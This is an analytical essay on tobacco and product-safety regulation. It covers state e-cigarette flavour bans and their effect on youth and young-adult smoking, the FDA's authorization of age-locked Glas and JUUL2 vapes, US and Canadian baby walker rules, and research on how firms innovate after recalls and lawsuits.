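*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six states that restricted flavours in 2019 or 2020 with states that did not, using surveys up to 2023. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used survey answers from 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. It adjusted for taxes, local bans, the pandemic and the lung-injury outbreak, and treated Maryland separately because the state's rule exempted menthol and refillable devices. UC San Diego (2026) described a study of 2.8 million Californian students whose cities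 and counties adopted bans at different times.

The table gives the changes in percentage points, relative to places without a ban.

| Study | Group | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | High-school students | No clear change | Up 1.8 in 2021, no clear change in 2023 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 18–24 | Down 6.7 in 2022 | Up 3.2 in 2023 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 25 and over | Down 1.2 in 2023 | No clear change |
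| Friedman and colleagues | Ages 18–29, daily use, outside Maryland | Down 3.6 | Up 2.2 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ages 18–29, daily use, Maryland | Down 1.1 | Down |
| UC San Diego | Californian students | Down, most after four years | No clear change |

For school students, then, the evidence that bans raise smoking is weak. For young adults it is stronger, but the size of the effect depends on how one reads a falling trend. Smoking fell in every group of states, so "up" in the table means that it fell more slowly. Among people aged 18 to 24, it went from 6.7% to 3.8% between 2019 and 2023 in states with a ban, and from 12.1% to 6.3% in states without one. The difference between the two changes is

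(3.8 − 6.7) − (6.3 − 12.1) = +2.9 points,

which is close to the 3.2 in the table. But in proportion, smoking fell by 43% in the states with a ban and by 48% in the others. If the ban states had matched the 48% fall, they would have ended at 3.5% instead of 3.8%, and the apparent effect of the ban shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.3. States that start with few smokers have less room to fall, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

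Two findings make the result harder to dismiss. Friedman and colleagues reached similar results when they repeated their analysis without the ten states with the highest smoking rates. Cheng and colleagues found the extra smoking mainly among people who vaped or used to vape, as one would expect if they were replacing one product with the other. Sales data also suggest that buyers switched to cigarettes. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, matched local and state rules to shop sales from 2018 to March 2023, and estimated that people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every pod that went unsold because of a ban. Some young adults probably smoked because of the bans, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

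Experts in a survey cited in the 2024 study estimated, on average, that vaping does 37% as much damage to healthy life expectancy as smoking. On that basis, having 3.6 fewer daily vapers per 100 young adults prevents as much harm as having 1.3 fewer daily smokers (3.6 × 0.37). The 2.2 additional daily smokers per 100 outweigh that benefit, so the bans would have been harmful on balance for this age group. The harm and benefit would have been equal if daily smoking had risen by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the study's margin of error of 1.0 to 3.4.

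### The San Francisco dispute

The dispute over methods began in 2021, when Friedman reported that after San Francisco banned flavoured tobacco, the odds that a high-school student had recently smoked were 2.24 times as high as trends elsewhere would have predicted. Tobacco companies cited the result. In *Youth tobacco use before and after flavoured tobacco sales restrictions*, Liu, Hartman and colleagues (2022) objected that the city had surveyed students in November and December 2018, before it began enforcing the ban in January 2019. The ban had taken effect in July 2018, but only 17% of shops were complying that December, according to the critics' account for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

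Friedman replied that the study had used the date when the law took effect and that the association held. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery systems*, a review of 30 studies, reports both sides of this dispute. It adds that the critics cited falling youth smoking in neighbouring Oakland after a partial ban there but did no formal analysis. One of the critics, Winickoff, is a paid expert witness in lawsuits against tobacco companies.

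The critics are right on their main point, that a rule five shops in six were ignoring is unlikely to have doubled teenage smoking within a few months. Something else probably happened in San Francisco. But their Oakland figures do not show that bans reduce smoking, because smoking was falling almost everywhere. The later studies cover many more places and run for years after enforcement began, and they have largely replaced this argument.

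### Britain's ban on single-use vapes

The United Kingdom banned single-use vapes from 1 June 2025, mainly to reduce litter and battery waste and partly because so many teenagers used them. Shops may now sell only vapes that can be recharged and refilled. The ban did not restrict flavours. Elf Bar and Lost Mary, two of the most popular disposable brands, released rechargeable versions with replaceable pods, in similar shapes and flavours and at a similar price.

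The makers redesigned their products to meet specifications in the law. Very little has changed about the nicotine, and how much waste the redesign saves depends on whether people recharge the new devices or throw them away like the old ones.

The FDA restricted reusable devices with flavoured pods, so American sellers moved to disposables. Britain banned disposables, so sellers there moved to reusable devices with flavoured pods. Sellers in both countries kept the flavours and the nicotine, which suggests that buyers cared about these far more than about the type of device.

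### Was the policy too narrow, or does demand defeat any ban?

Many public health researchers blame the design of the 2020 policy and its weak enforcement. Halpern-Felsher, the senior author of the Stanford study, called the FDA's approach "a game of whack-a-mole" and wants rules that cover every nicotine product at once. The opposing argument is that people who want nicotine will get it from somewhere, so a wider ban only sends them to illegal sellers or to cigarettes. The history of Puff Bar fits both accounts, which differ on what would happen if a ban were broad and officials enforced it.

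Massachusetts is the best test. It temporarily stopped all e-cigarette sales in September 2019, then banned every flavoured tobacco product, including menthol cigarettes. Many of its towns already had similar rules. *The impact of two state-level approaches* compares Massachusetts with New Jersey, which banned flavoured e-cigarettes but not other flavoured tobacco. Shop sales of fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes fell by more than 99% in Massachusetts. In New Jersey, only menthol e-cigarettes showed a clear fall, and sales of some flavoured cigars rose nearly fivefold. Shop figures miss what people bought across the state line, but surveys also show that vaping fell in Massachusetts. Among people aged 18 to 24, it was 12.8 percentage points lower in 2023 than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, the largest drop that Cheng and colleagues found in any state.

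Enforcement also mattered within California. Local bans had their largest effect about four years after they began, and the UC San Diego researchers think this is because cities gradually widened their definitions and strengthened enforcement. After the statewide ban of December 2022, monthly shop sales of e-cigarettes fell by 46% in eighteen months. Part of that was a national decline, and fewer disposables can hold as much nicotine if they are larger. Sellers still found a loophole in "clear" products, which probably contain a cooling agent other than menthol. Sales of these rose from 7,500 to 55,300 units a month, but this offset only about a tenth of the fall in other flavours.

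The breadth and enforcement of a ban clearly affect how many people vape, so demand does not defeat every ban. The steep national fall in teenage vaping is another reason to doubt that demand is fixed. The argument from demand is stronger for cigarettes. Smoking among young people was higher than expected in every state with a ban, including Massachusetts, and closing gaps in the rules for e-cigarettes does not help someone who buys cigarettes instead. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* found that tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes made up for some of the lost demand in New York, Rhode Island and Washington. In Massachusetts, sales of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes fell too, so fewer people there moved to a milder substitute.

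Maryland may have limited the shift from vaping to smoking by leaving menthol and refillable devices on sale. Friedman and colleagues (2024) found that both vaping and smoking fell there among people aged 18 to 29. Cheng and colleagues found less smoking among Marylanders aged 25 and over but more among those under 25, so the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify copying the rule. Surveys that follow the same people before and after a ban would help most, because they would record who moved from vaping to smoking.

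The FDA no longer sets its enforcement priorities by type of device. *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (FDA, 2026) withdrew the 2020 policy in May and noted that young people had moved to disposables. The agency now generally does not act against a product if its maker has filed an application complete enough for scientific review, which for a flavoured product must include the data needed to judge its effect on public health. Products that look like toys or phones, or that carry cartoon characters, remain targets. Sellers can no longer escape the priority list by changing the type of device, and they have a reason to collect safety evidence. But a flavoured vape can now stay on sale while the FDA reviews its application, and the agency's past reviews have been slow.

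## Whether a defined way back to market produces safer designs: age-locked vapes and baby walkers

Since 2016, e-cigarette companies have been able to sell flavours legally in the United States if they win FDA authorization. In 2026, Glas became the first to win it for a flavour other than tobacco or menthol, with a vape that stays locked until its owner proves they are old enough to use it. This seems to support the view that firms will build safer products when they know what the regulator requires for a return to market. Baby walkers allow a different comparison, because Canada banned them while the United States set a test for them to pass.

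### What an applicant has to show

In its public-health test for e-cigarettes, the FDA mainly weighs the benefit of adult smokers switching from cigarettes against the harm of teenagers starting to vape. The more harm the agency expects, the more benefit the company has to prove, according to the FDA's *Director’s Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026).

Flavours raise the expected harm. In 2024, 88% of the young people who vaped used a flavoured product, and 63% used fruit flavours. The FDA therefore expects the maker of a flavoured vape to show either that the flavour helps smokers quit or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured vape does, or that minors will not be able to use the product. Evidence that a flavour helps smokers normally comes from a randomized trial or a study that follows smokers over time. The agency considers limits on advertising and shop sales insufficient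 to show that minors will not be able to use the product, but a lock built into the device may be enough.

Every applicant must also submit data on chemistry, toxicity and manufacturing. Cigarette makers can instead sell a new cigarette if it has the same characteristics as an older one, or raises no different questions of public health, according to the FDA. It is easier to show that a new cigarette resembles an old one than to show that a mango vape benefits the population, so the rules favour the more harmful product. The FDA does refuse some cigarettes, including 28 in April 2026, according to its *CTP Newsroom*.

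Applicants had to work out much of this for themselves. Makers of products already on sale had to apply by September 2020, but the FDA did not publish its draft guidance on flavours until March 2026. Under President Biden, the agency rejected more than 26 million applications for flavoured products, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After the FDA spent years rejecting over flavored vape products*. Manufacturers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2025 that the FDA could refuse products it believed might appeal to children. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, holding that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban", according to Anderson (2026), in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*. The way onto the market was therefore poorly defined for most of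 this period.

### Nearly five years in review

Glas, a small Los Angeles company, applied on 21 July 2021. Regulators at first rejected the application, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story. The filing history in FDA's *Marketing Granted Orders* for the device lists two deficiency letters, sent in April 2023 and August 2024. Glas sent its last reply in April 2025 and complained of unreasonable delay in January 2026.

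In February 2026, FDA scientists signed off on several of the flavours, but a senior official who reported to the commissioner, Marty Makary, blocked the decision. The FDA authorized the device and a tobacco pod on 12 March. On 5 May it authorized two menthol pods, a mango pod (sold as "Gold") and a blueberry pod ("Sapphire").

It is hard to say how far the FDA's conditions produced the lock. The agency had made clear for years that teenage vaping was the obstacle, so a company had good reason to work on it. But the FDA did not confirm that effective age checks were another way for a flavoured product to qualify until it announced the May decision. Glas waited nearly five years to find out which solution would count, and a small firm without other income could easily have run out of money in that time.

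### How the lock works and how well

To switch on the Glas G2, a buyer downloads an app and proves with a government-issued ID that they are at least 21. The app pairs the vape with the buyer's phone by Bluetooth, and the vape then works only within about ten metres of the phone. The app also runs biometric checks at random times to confirm that the registered owner is using the vape. The device accepts only genuine Glas pods, each with its own encryption, and users cannot refill them. This matters because locking the device would do little good if the pods worked in other devices.

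Glas tested the system on 43 people under 21, and none could activate the device. This rules out the lock failing often, but not occasionally. If 7% of people under 21 could get past it, there would be about a 4% chance (0.93^43) that none of the 43 would succeed. If 5% could, the chance would be 11%. The FDA acknowledged that the sample was small and the conditions controlled, and that some risk to young people might remain.

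The bigger weakness is probably sharing, since a 21-year-old friend can pass the age check and hand the vape to a minor. The FDA's press release suggests that the device stops as soon as it is separated from the phone, but according to the agency's memo, it locks only after an hour. The random checks would catch some borrowers. Still, the 43 young people tried to activate a vape themselves, whereas most teenagers with an older brother would get him to do it.

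The lock also shuts out some adults. Between 4% and 17% of the 120 adults over 21 in Glas's studies did not complete the age check. Some of them are smokers who might otherwise have switched to vaping.

### Do mango and blueberry help smokers?

Glas ran a three-month trial with 400 adults who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and did not intend to quit. National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the results that the company presented at a conference:

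| What the smokers received | Stopped smoking completely |
|---|---|
| Glas tobacco pods | 21% |
| Glas menthol pods | 21% |
| Glas mango and blueberry pods | 13% |
| NJOY tobacco-flavoured vape, already authorized | 11% |

In each of the Glas groups, 45% or 46% of smokers cut their cigarettes by at least half. The FDA's memo gives slightly different figures, with 12% to 18% switching completely depending on the pod, but the agency also found no statistically significant advantage for the fruit or menthol pods over tobacco flavour.

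The trial was too small to show that fruit was worse, either. If the groups were equal in size, at about 100 people each, the eight-point gap between 21% and 13% has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

The FDA compared Glas's switching rates with published studies in which fewer than 6% of smokers had quit after 6 to 12 months with little or no help. That comparison makes the product look better than it should, because many people who quit for a month go back to smoking within a year. The NJOY group is a fairer comparison, and the switching rate for the fruit pods was only two percentage points higher.

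The strongest argument against the authorization is that smokers could already buy the same device with a tobacco pod from March. If mango helps no more smokers than tobacco does, authorizing it adds no clear benefit to justify even a small risk to teenagers. Juul and NJOY had to meet a higher standard for their flavoured vapes, showing that menthol users were significantly more likely to quit or cut down than people who vaped tobacco flavour.

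The best reply is that a trial assigns flavours, whereas people in a shop choose their own. Some smokers will never try a tobacco-flavoured vape, and a trial like Glas's cannot count them. About 14% of flavoured-vape users surveyed after the 2020 policy said they had moved to burned tobacco, which gives this argument some support. But Glas did not measure what smokers would do when choosing for themselves.

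The vapour from the new pods is also no cleaner than that from e-cigarettes already on sale. The FDA estimated 286 to 2,000 extra cancers per 100,000 lifetime users of Glas products, against a median of 264 for the e-cigarettes it had authorized by July 2025. The memo gives a figure of 10,000 for cigarettes, though its percentages imply about 20,000. With either figure, switching from cigarettes to Glas greatly reduces the risk, but switching from another authorized vape may raise it. Any contribution Glas makes to safety comes from limiting who can use the device.

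### Conditions, and grounds for withdrawal

The FDA may not be able to predict how teenagers will behave, but it can attach conditions and change its mind. The March order for the device requires Glas to:

- check buyers' age and identity against independent records for online sales;
- aim paid digital advertising only at people whose age someone has verified;
- advertise on television or radio only where at least 85% of the audience is 21 or over;
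- give the FDA 30 days' notice of advertising, for the first six months in most media and permanently for broadcasts;
- report serious and unexpected health problems within 15 days;
- report every year on sales, buyers' ages and how well its age checks work.

According to the May announcement, the company must also assess how well its youth-prevention measures work. The FDA can suspend or withdraw an authorization if selling the product no longer protects public health. The agency's examples of such a change include a notable rise in use among young people, fewer smokers switching than it expected, and new evidence of harm.

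Any modification makes an authorized vape a new product, which needs its own review. This prevents Glas from winning approval with a strict lock and then loosening it without permission, but it may also slow improvements. If teenagers found a way around the lock, a redesigned device would have to go back to the FDA, which took years to review the original, although the agency does offer a shorter application that reuses the earlier data.

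These conditions are far more demanding than anything the CPSC requires of a crib maker after sale, and they depend on the FDA to enforce them. The FDA has never had to decide how large a rise in teenage use of one brand is too large. It has not published a figure that would trigger a withdrawal, so companies have no threshold to plan around and critics cannot hold the agency to one.

### JUUL2 and the optional lock

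Three months later the FDA authorized a second vape with an age-checking app. JUUL2, which comes with tobacco and menthol pods, is Juul's first new device since the original launched more than a decade ago, according to ABC News' *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (2026). Its owner can use an app for people aged 21 and over to lock the vape so that nobody else can use it. Clearing the Air's *FDA authorises JUUL2 as second vape with age-gating technology* (2026) contrasts this optional app with the compulsory system in the Glas device.

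An optional lock may keep a toddler or a curious fourteen-year-old from using a parent's vape if the parent turns it on. But a teenager who has their own vape, such as a JUUL2 from a friend, has no reason to turn the lock on.

The FDA could justify its decision without the lock. In company studies, 28.4% to 49.3% of smokers who used the menthol pod had stopped smoking at six weeks, compared with 19.9% to 34.6% of those who used the tobacco pod, according to the FDA. CStore Decisions' *FDA Authorizes Three New Vape Products* reported that the agency decided this added benefit outweighed menthol's appeal to young people. The sales conditions for JUUL2 in FDA's *Marketing Granted Orders* (2026) closely resemble those for Glas. Juul must also test every batch of pods for nicotine, acidity and bacterial toxins before selling it.

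Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a caucus against youth vaping, objected that the FDA itself had acknowledged that menthol appeals to young people (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Blasts FDA Decision to Authorize New JUUL2 Vaping Products*, 2026). He was right, but the evidence that menthol helped adults was much better for JUUL2 than for Glas.

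The two companies therefore built different locks. Glas could not show that its flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did, so it needed a lock that kept minors out. Juul could show an advantage for menthol, and it let customers choose whether to use the lock. This is decent evidence that firms build as much safety as the conditions require. An application from Juul for fruit flavours would be a stronger test. CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026) reports that Juul's chief executive, K.C. Crosthwaite, said the company would seek authorization for flavours "beyond tobacco and menthol".

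### Political pressure and a weaker incentive

Two days after the Glas decision, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had pressed Makary to allow the products and had rebuked him for moving too slowly. Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to "save vaping", and a subsidiary of Reynolds American, which makes the Vuse vape, had donated to that campaign. A White House spokesman replied that only science guided its health policy.

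The reported pressure does not prove that the decision was wrong. The FDA's scientists had already signed off on several flavours in February, before a senior official stopped them, so the president may have been pushing for what the reviewers already supported. But other details give reason for doubt. The agency published its memo more than a month after the decision. The memo was six pages long, compared with more than 90 for Juul's menthol products in 2025, and it didn't give the number of smokers in the trial. The decision was also hard to reconcile with the FDA's own recent guidelines, which set a high burden of proof for fruit and dessert flavours.

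Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, objected in a letter arguing that children are drawn to whichever flavours are easiest to get, according to Scientific American's *Anti-nicotine advocates and lawmakers criticize the FDA's decision to approve flavored vapes*. Truth Initiative, which campaigns against youth tobacco use, was more patient, calling the products a "key test case".

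Politics also affects what other firms expect. The FDA's May 2026 policy of generally leaving alone vapes with a complete application on file surprised senior officials in its own tobacco centre, according to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Makary resigned soon after the agency posted the policy.

Then Reynolds began to market flavoured Vuse Pro pods for a device with no age lock, and Glas asked the FDA whether a lock was necessary. Bret Koplow, the director of the agency's tobacco centre, replied on 26 October that it was not, and that companies could offer other evidence. This account comes from CaraComp's *Age Verification* (2026), a face-recognition company's blog post that relied on the trade site Vaping360. The source is weak, but the account is consistent with what the FDA had stated in May. The FDA had published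 no authorization for the Vuse Pro pods by the end of October.

If that account is right, Glas spent years building an age lock and now competes with a much larger company that sells flavours without one. In the simple model of a firm's choice, redesigning has become less profitable than it was, and avoiding a redesign more so. The next small company may reasonably decide to file an application and sell in the meantime rather than invent a lock.

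Unauthorized disposables are a further problem, since they come in fruit and candy flavours and work without an ID check. After the JUUL2 decision, Americans could legally buy 48 e-cigarette products, while thousands of disposables were on sale illegally. A lock makes an authorized vape slightly worse for its adult users, and some will prefer an illegal one without one. The authorized market is not collapsing, however. Juul's sales fell by only 1.6% in the year to late July, while sales in the whole category fell by nearly 12%, according to C-Store Dive.

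### Are minors using the locked vapes?

Nobody knows yet whether age locks on vapes work. The latest national survey of students dates from 2025, before the Glas device or JUUL2 was legal, and Glas's first annual report on the device covers the year to March 2027. The Associated Press reported in August that teenagers who vape mostly use unauthorized disposables from China. That does not show that Glas's lock works, because Glas is a small brand that few people of any age had bought.

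The national survey may include too few vapers to show whether students use Glas devices. Only about 1,230 of the students it covered in 2025 vaped. If one in a hundred of them had used a Glas device, the survey would have found about 12, too few to distinguish from a few mistaken answers. Nationally, the same share would be more than 14,000 students.

A better test would look at how minors obtain the vapes they use. Comparing the number of devices of each brand that schools confiscate with that brand's adult sales would show whether locked vapes turn up less often than unlocked ones. Glas could also report how often its random checks fail, as a rough measure of lending. The order requires Glas to summarize how well its age checks work, but the FDA does not have to publish that summary.

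Any change in teenage vaping will be hard to attribute to the age lock alone, because it had been falling for years before the FDA authorized the device.

### Baby walkers in two countries

Baby walkers largely avoid the selection effect that distorts comparisons of bans and standards, because Canada banned them while the United States set safety standards for them.

A baby walker is a seat in a wheeled frame that lets a baby who cannot walk push itself around. A baby in one can travel more than three feet in a second, and the worst accidents tend to be falls down stairs. Canada banned walkers in April 2004, including imports and second-hand sales. It set no test that a walker could pass to return to the market.

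The United States kept baby walkers legal. The CPSC began work on a federal rule in 1994, and in 1997 ASTM added a stair-fall requirement to its voluntary standard. A walker had to be too wide for a standard doorway or have a feature that stopped it at the edge of a step. Manufacturers put strips on the underside that grip the floor when a wheel drops over the edge. In 2010 the CPSC made a stricter version of the standard mandatory. In the test, a laboratory sends a walker with a dummy in it across a platform, and the walker must not fall off.

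Sims and others (*Pediatrics*, 2018) used a national sample of emergency departments to estimate that children under 15 months old had about 230,700 walker injuries between 1990 and 2014. Nine in ten were to the head or neck, and 74% came from falls down stairs. Injuries fell 84.5%, from about 20,650 in 1990 to 3,200 in 2003, and falls down stairs dropped by 91%.

So most of the improvement came before the federal rule, and even before Canada's ban. Some of it had nothing to do with walker design. From the mid-1990s, parents could buy stationary activity centres, which have a similar seat and toys but no wheels, and families who bought these instead of walkers helped reduce injuries. Paediatricians were also warning parents against walkers throughout this time.

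The injuries that did not involve stairs can serve as a rough comparison group, because fewer walkers in use would reduce them too, while a strip that stops a walker at a step would not. Suppose that three quarters of the injuries in 1990 were stair falls, close to the share for the whole period. The calculation then runs as follows:

| | 1990 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls down stairs | 15,490 | 1,390 | −91% |
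| Other walker injuries | 5,160 | 1,810 | −65% |
| All walker injuries | 20,650 | 3,200 | −84.5% |

If stair falls had dropped by only 65%, there would have been about 5,400 in 2003 instead of 1,390. On this estimate, the redesign was preventing about 4,000 injuries a year by then. The figure is approximate because the 1990 split is an assumption, and because families with stairs may have given up their walkers faster than others, which would make the redesign look better than it was. But a gap this wide is difficult to explain without the new design.

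The evidence for the mandatory rule is weaker. Sims and colleagues found that injuries averaged 22.7% lower in the four years after the rule than in the four years before. They thought the standard was partly responsible, along with falling use of walkers and the disappearance of old ones from homes. Injuries had already been falling for a long time, so some further decline was likely even without the rule.

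By 2014 American hospitals were still treating about 2,000 walker injuries a year. A ban could have prevented roughly that many, less any injuries the substitutes caused. Canada has about a tenth as many births, so at the American rate it would have had around 200 a year without its ban. Those injuries are worth preventing, but they are few compared with the number that the redesign and the move to activity centres had already prevented in the United States. Canada's ban also started from a lower base, because large retailers there had mostly stopped stocking walkers years earlier.

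The American Academy of Pediatrics has nonetheless called for an American ban since 2001. A walker that stops at the stairs can still carry a baby to a hot oven door or a swimming pool, and a parent across the room may not get there in time. Walkers do not teach babies to walk, so families lose little without them. The argument for the standard is that parents who want a walker can have one with most of the danger removed, so they have less reason to use an old model.

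The standard clearly did more than Canada's ban to improve design, since it led manufacturers to add a part that kept babies from falling downstairs, while the ban gave them no reason to design a safer walker. The ban may still have reduced injuries slightly more, because Canadian parents already had a good substitute in the activity centre, which lacks the wheels that made walkers dangerous.

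## What studies of many firms show about redesign after recalls

Lawn darts, the Rock 'n Play and Juul are famous partly because so much went wrong, so they may not be typical of what happens after a withdrawal. To find more general patterns, researchers have followed whole industries through many recalls, safety warnings and lawsuits. In their review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that studies of the consequences have mostly dealt with damage to the recalling firm, such as lost sales or a lower share price. Fewer studies have examined what the firm or its competitors brought out next, and most of these cover medical devices, drugs or cars, where government databases record failures in detail.

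### Who brings out the next product

Records on medical devices are especially good because makers must apply to the FDA before selling most new devices, and the agency also keeps a database of recalls. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, matched the two sets of records for 2003 to 2015. The data included 16,456 applications for devices that closely resemble one already on sale, such as a simple catheter, and 191 for novel or high-risk devices that need full premarket approval. They then estimated how many days sooner or later a firm filed its next application when it or its competitors had more recalls in the previous two years. The method accounts for lasting differences between firms and between products, so it mostly compares each firm with itself at other times.

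Firms filed applications more slowly after their own recalls and faster after competitors' recalls. On average, a firm filed an application for one of the simpler devices about every 160 days. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers usually vary) in the firm's own recalls lengthened that gap by 75 days, while a rise of one standard deviation in competitors' recalls shortened it by 42 days. Nearly all of the faster filing after competitors' recalls came from firms active in many fields, and the effect was strongest in markets with few sellers. For the novel devices, the effects were clear only when the recall was in the same or a closely related field, and those estimates are rough because they are based on 191 applications.

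Guidant, a maker of implantable defibrillators, fits the pattern. It recalled several of its best-selling models in 2005 after patients died, and it did not apply to sell a new one for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, applied to sell new models soon after the recall. But Boston Scientific took over Guidant in 2006, which may explain part of Guidant's delay.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In the 2019 paper, one recall delayed the firm's next simple device of the same type by 197 days. In a later version that Stern presented, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, the delay was at most 43 days, though that still cost a firm more than $10 million in revenue. Competitors sped up only if they sold a broad range of products or were publicly traded.

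Lawsuits have a different effect on competitors. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, published in a journal in 2026) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, in which federal courts combine the claims of hundreds or thousands of patients. Without a lawsuit under way, a firm had about a 37% chance each year of applying to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. It also fell for other firms selling the same type of device, by about half as much. Neither group applied less often in other product categories.

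A type of device that is failing in hospitals may attract lawyers and put off investors at the same time. To separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of the failures themselves, Galasso and Luo used the fact that, between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device send some reports of injuries and malfunctions to a database that the public could not see. Lawyers search the public reports for possible clients, and only the public reports predicted lawsuits. Firms that filed many hidden reports therefore faced fewer lawsuits than their devices' problems would suggest, for reasons that probably had little to do with their plans for new products. Estimates based on this difference showed an even larger fall during litigation. The main weakness is that the lawsuits affected only 28 of the 2,089 product categories, so a few big cases account for much of the result.

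Drug companies respond in almost the opposite way. Krieger, Li and Thakor (2022), in *Find and Replace*, studied what drug makers did after the FDA issued a public health advisory, which warns about a drug already on sale. The affected firms spent more on research and development, and according to an earlier summary by Thakor, they borrowed to do so. They spent most of the increase on buying projects from other firms, especially if they had few promising drugs of their own. Competitors cut back on projects, according to Galasso and Luo's summary of the results. A purchased project may treat a different illness, so it replaces the lost revenue but not necessarily the drug that prompted the warning. Someone else had also already invented the purchased drug, although the sale may have provided the money to bring it to patients.

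Ball and colleagues offer a likely reason for the contrast. When a well-established device fails, the fault usually lies with one maker's version and competitors can take its customers, whereas a drug's failure may alert competitors to the same danger in their own drugs. Lawsuits over a device can also spread doubt to other firms, because lawyers who win against one firm may sue the next.

A recall can also make shoppers wary of companies that recalled nothing. The CPSC issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, 80% more than the year before, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many involved lead paint, and almost all the toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, compared each maker's sales of the types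 of toy it had recalled with its sales of other types. The recalled types lost sales and the maker's other toys did not, but companies with no recalls also suffered large losses. A careful toy maker therefore had little to gain from its competitors' recalls. The result concerns sales, not design, and comes from a single, heavily publicized year in which parents may have been avoiding Chinese toys generally.

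Innovation can continue even when a whole type of product comes under doubt. In late 2009, the press reported that CT scanners, which build up images from X-rays, had given patients excessive doses of radiation. Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents and FDA clearances for radiation-based diagnostic devices with those for other devices, before and after the reports. Firms developed more technology to reduce the risk and brought out more new products, even though an appendix shows that the FDA was by then taking much longer to approve radiation devices. Hospitals still needed scanners and could still buy them, and makers could measure and advertise a lower dose. Publicity and closer attention from the FDA arrived together, so it is hard to tell whether customers or the regulator pushed the firms more.

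A firm whose own products have no defect can still lose the materials it needs to develop new ones. After a maker of jaw implants filed for bankruptcy, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied its material. Other large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found a large fall in innovation in implants, relative to products less exposed to the lawsuits, but no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. The implant makers could have designed safer implants, but it was their suppliers who decided to leave the market.

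### Do forced withdrawals teach less than voluntary ones?

Theories of how organisations learn differ on whether firms learn more from voluntary or mandatory recalls. A firm that chooses to recall a product may investigate the cause more thoroughly, while one ordered to recall it may do the minimum and defend itself. But a complacent firm may not look for the cause until it is ordered to recall the product.

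Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared the effects of voluntary and mandated recalls, using all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. They measured learning by how many involuntary recalls a carmaker had later. Voluntary recalls reduced that number more than mandated ones did, which they attribute at least partly to shallower learning after a mandate. The difference varied between specialist carmakers and those with a wide product range.

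The result is plausible, but a carmaker that readily recalls its own cars leaves the government fewer recalls to order, so its involuntary recalls could fall even if its cars got no better. Carmakers that recall voluntarily may also be more careful in other ways. "Voluntary" recalls also include those made under pressure, such as Fisher-Price's recall of the Rock 'n Play. Every device recall that Ball and colleagues studied was formally voluntary, although the FDA could have ordered recalls, so their work cannot settle the question either.

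Galasso and Luo's work on lawsuits suggests another way that legal pressure can discourage redesign. A firm may learn what is wrong with its product and still hesitate to fix it, because in some states plaintiffs can present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. The timing fits this explanation. Applications for new devices dropped soon after the lawsuits began, stayed low until the lawsuits ended, however long that took, and returned to their old level from about the second year afterward. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, applications should have recovered before the longest lawsuits ended. Meanwhile, the same firms kept patenting, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety.

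These firms seem to have kept learning while they were being sued, but put off selling the results. This delay is a different problem from the shallow learning that Haunschild and Rhee describe. Galasso and Luo suggest a different remedy for it, which is to shorten the lawsuits, for example with a fixed timetable.

### Safer, or only new?

Most of these studies count new products, and a new product can have the same fault as the old one. The FDA clears the simpler devices if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Almost all the applications that Ball and colleagues counted were for this kind of clearance. It saves makers from repeating old tests, but also lets a flaw pass from one generation to the next. McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, reported on medical research linking repeated recalls of a device to recalls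 of later devices that cited it as their model.

Full premarket approval is stricter, but it does not guarantee a safe product either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023 and found 68 recalls by July 2025, equal to 35.2% of the devices. Some of those recalls will have been for small corrections, since the FDA counts a repair as a recall, but a regulator that calls a product safe because it passed review will still often be wrong.

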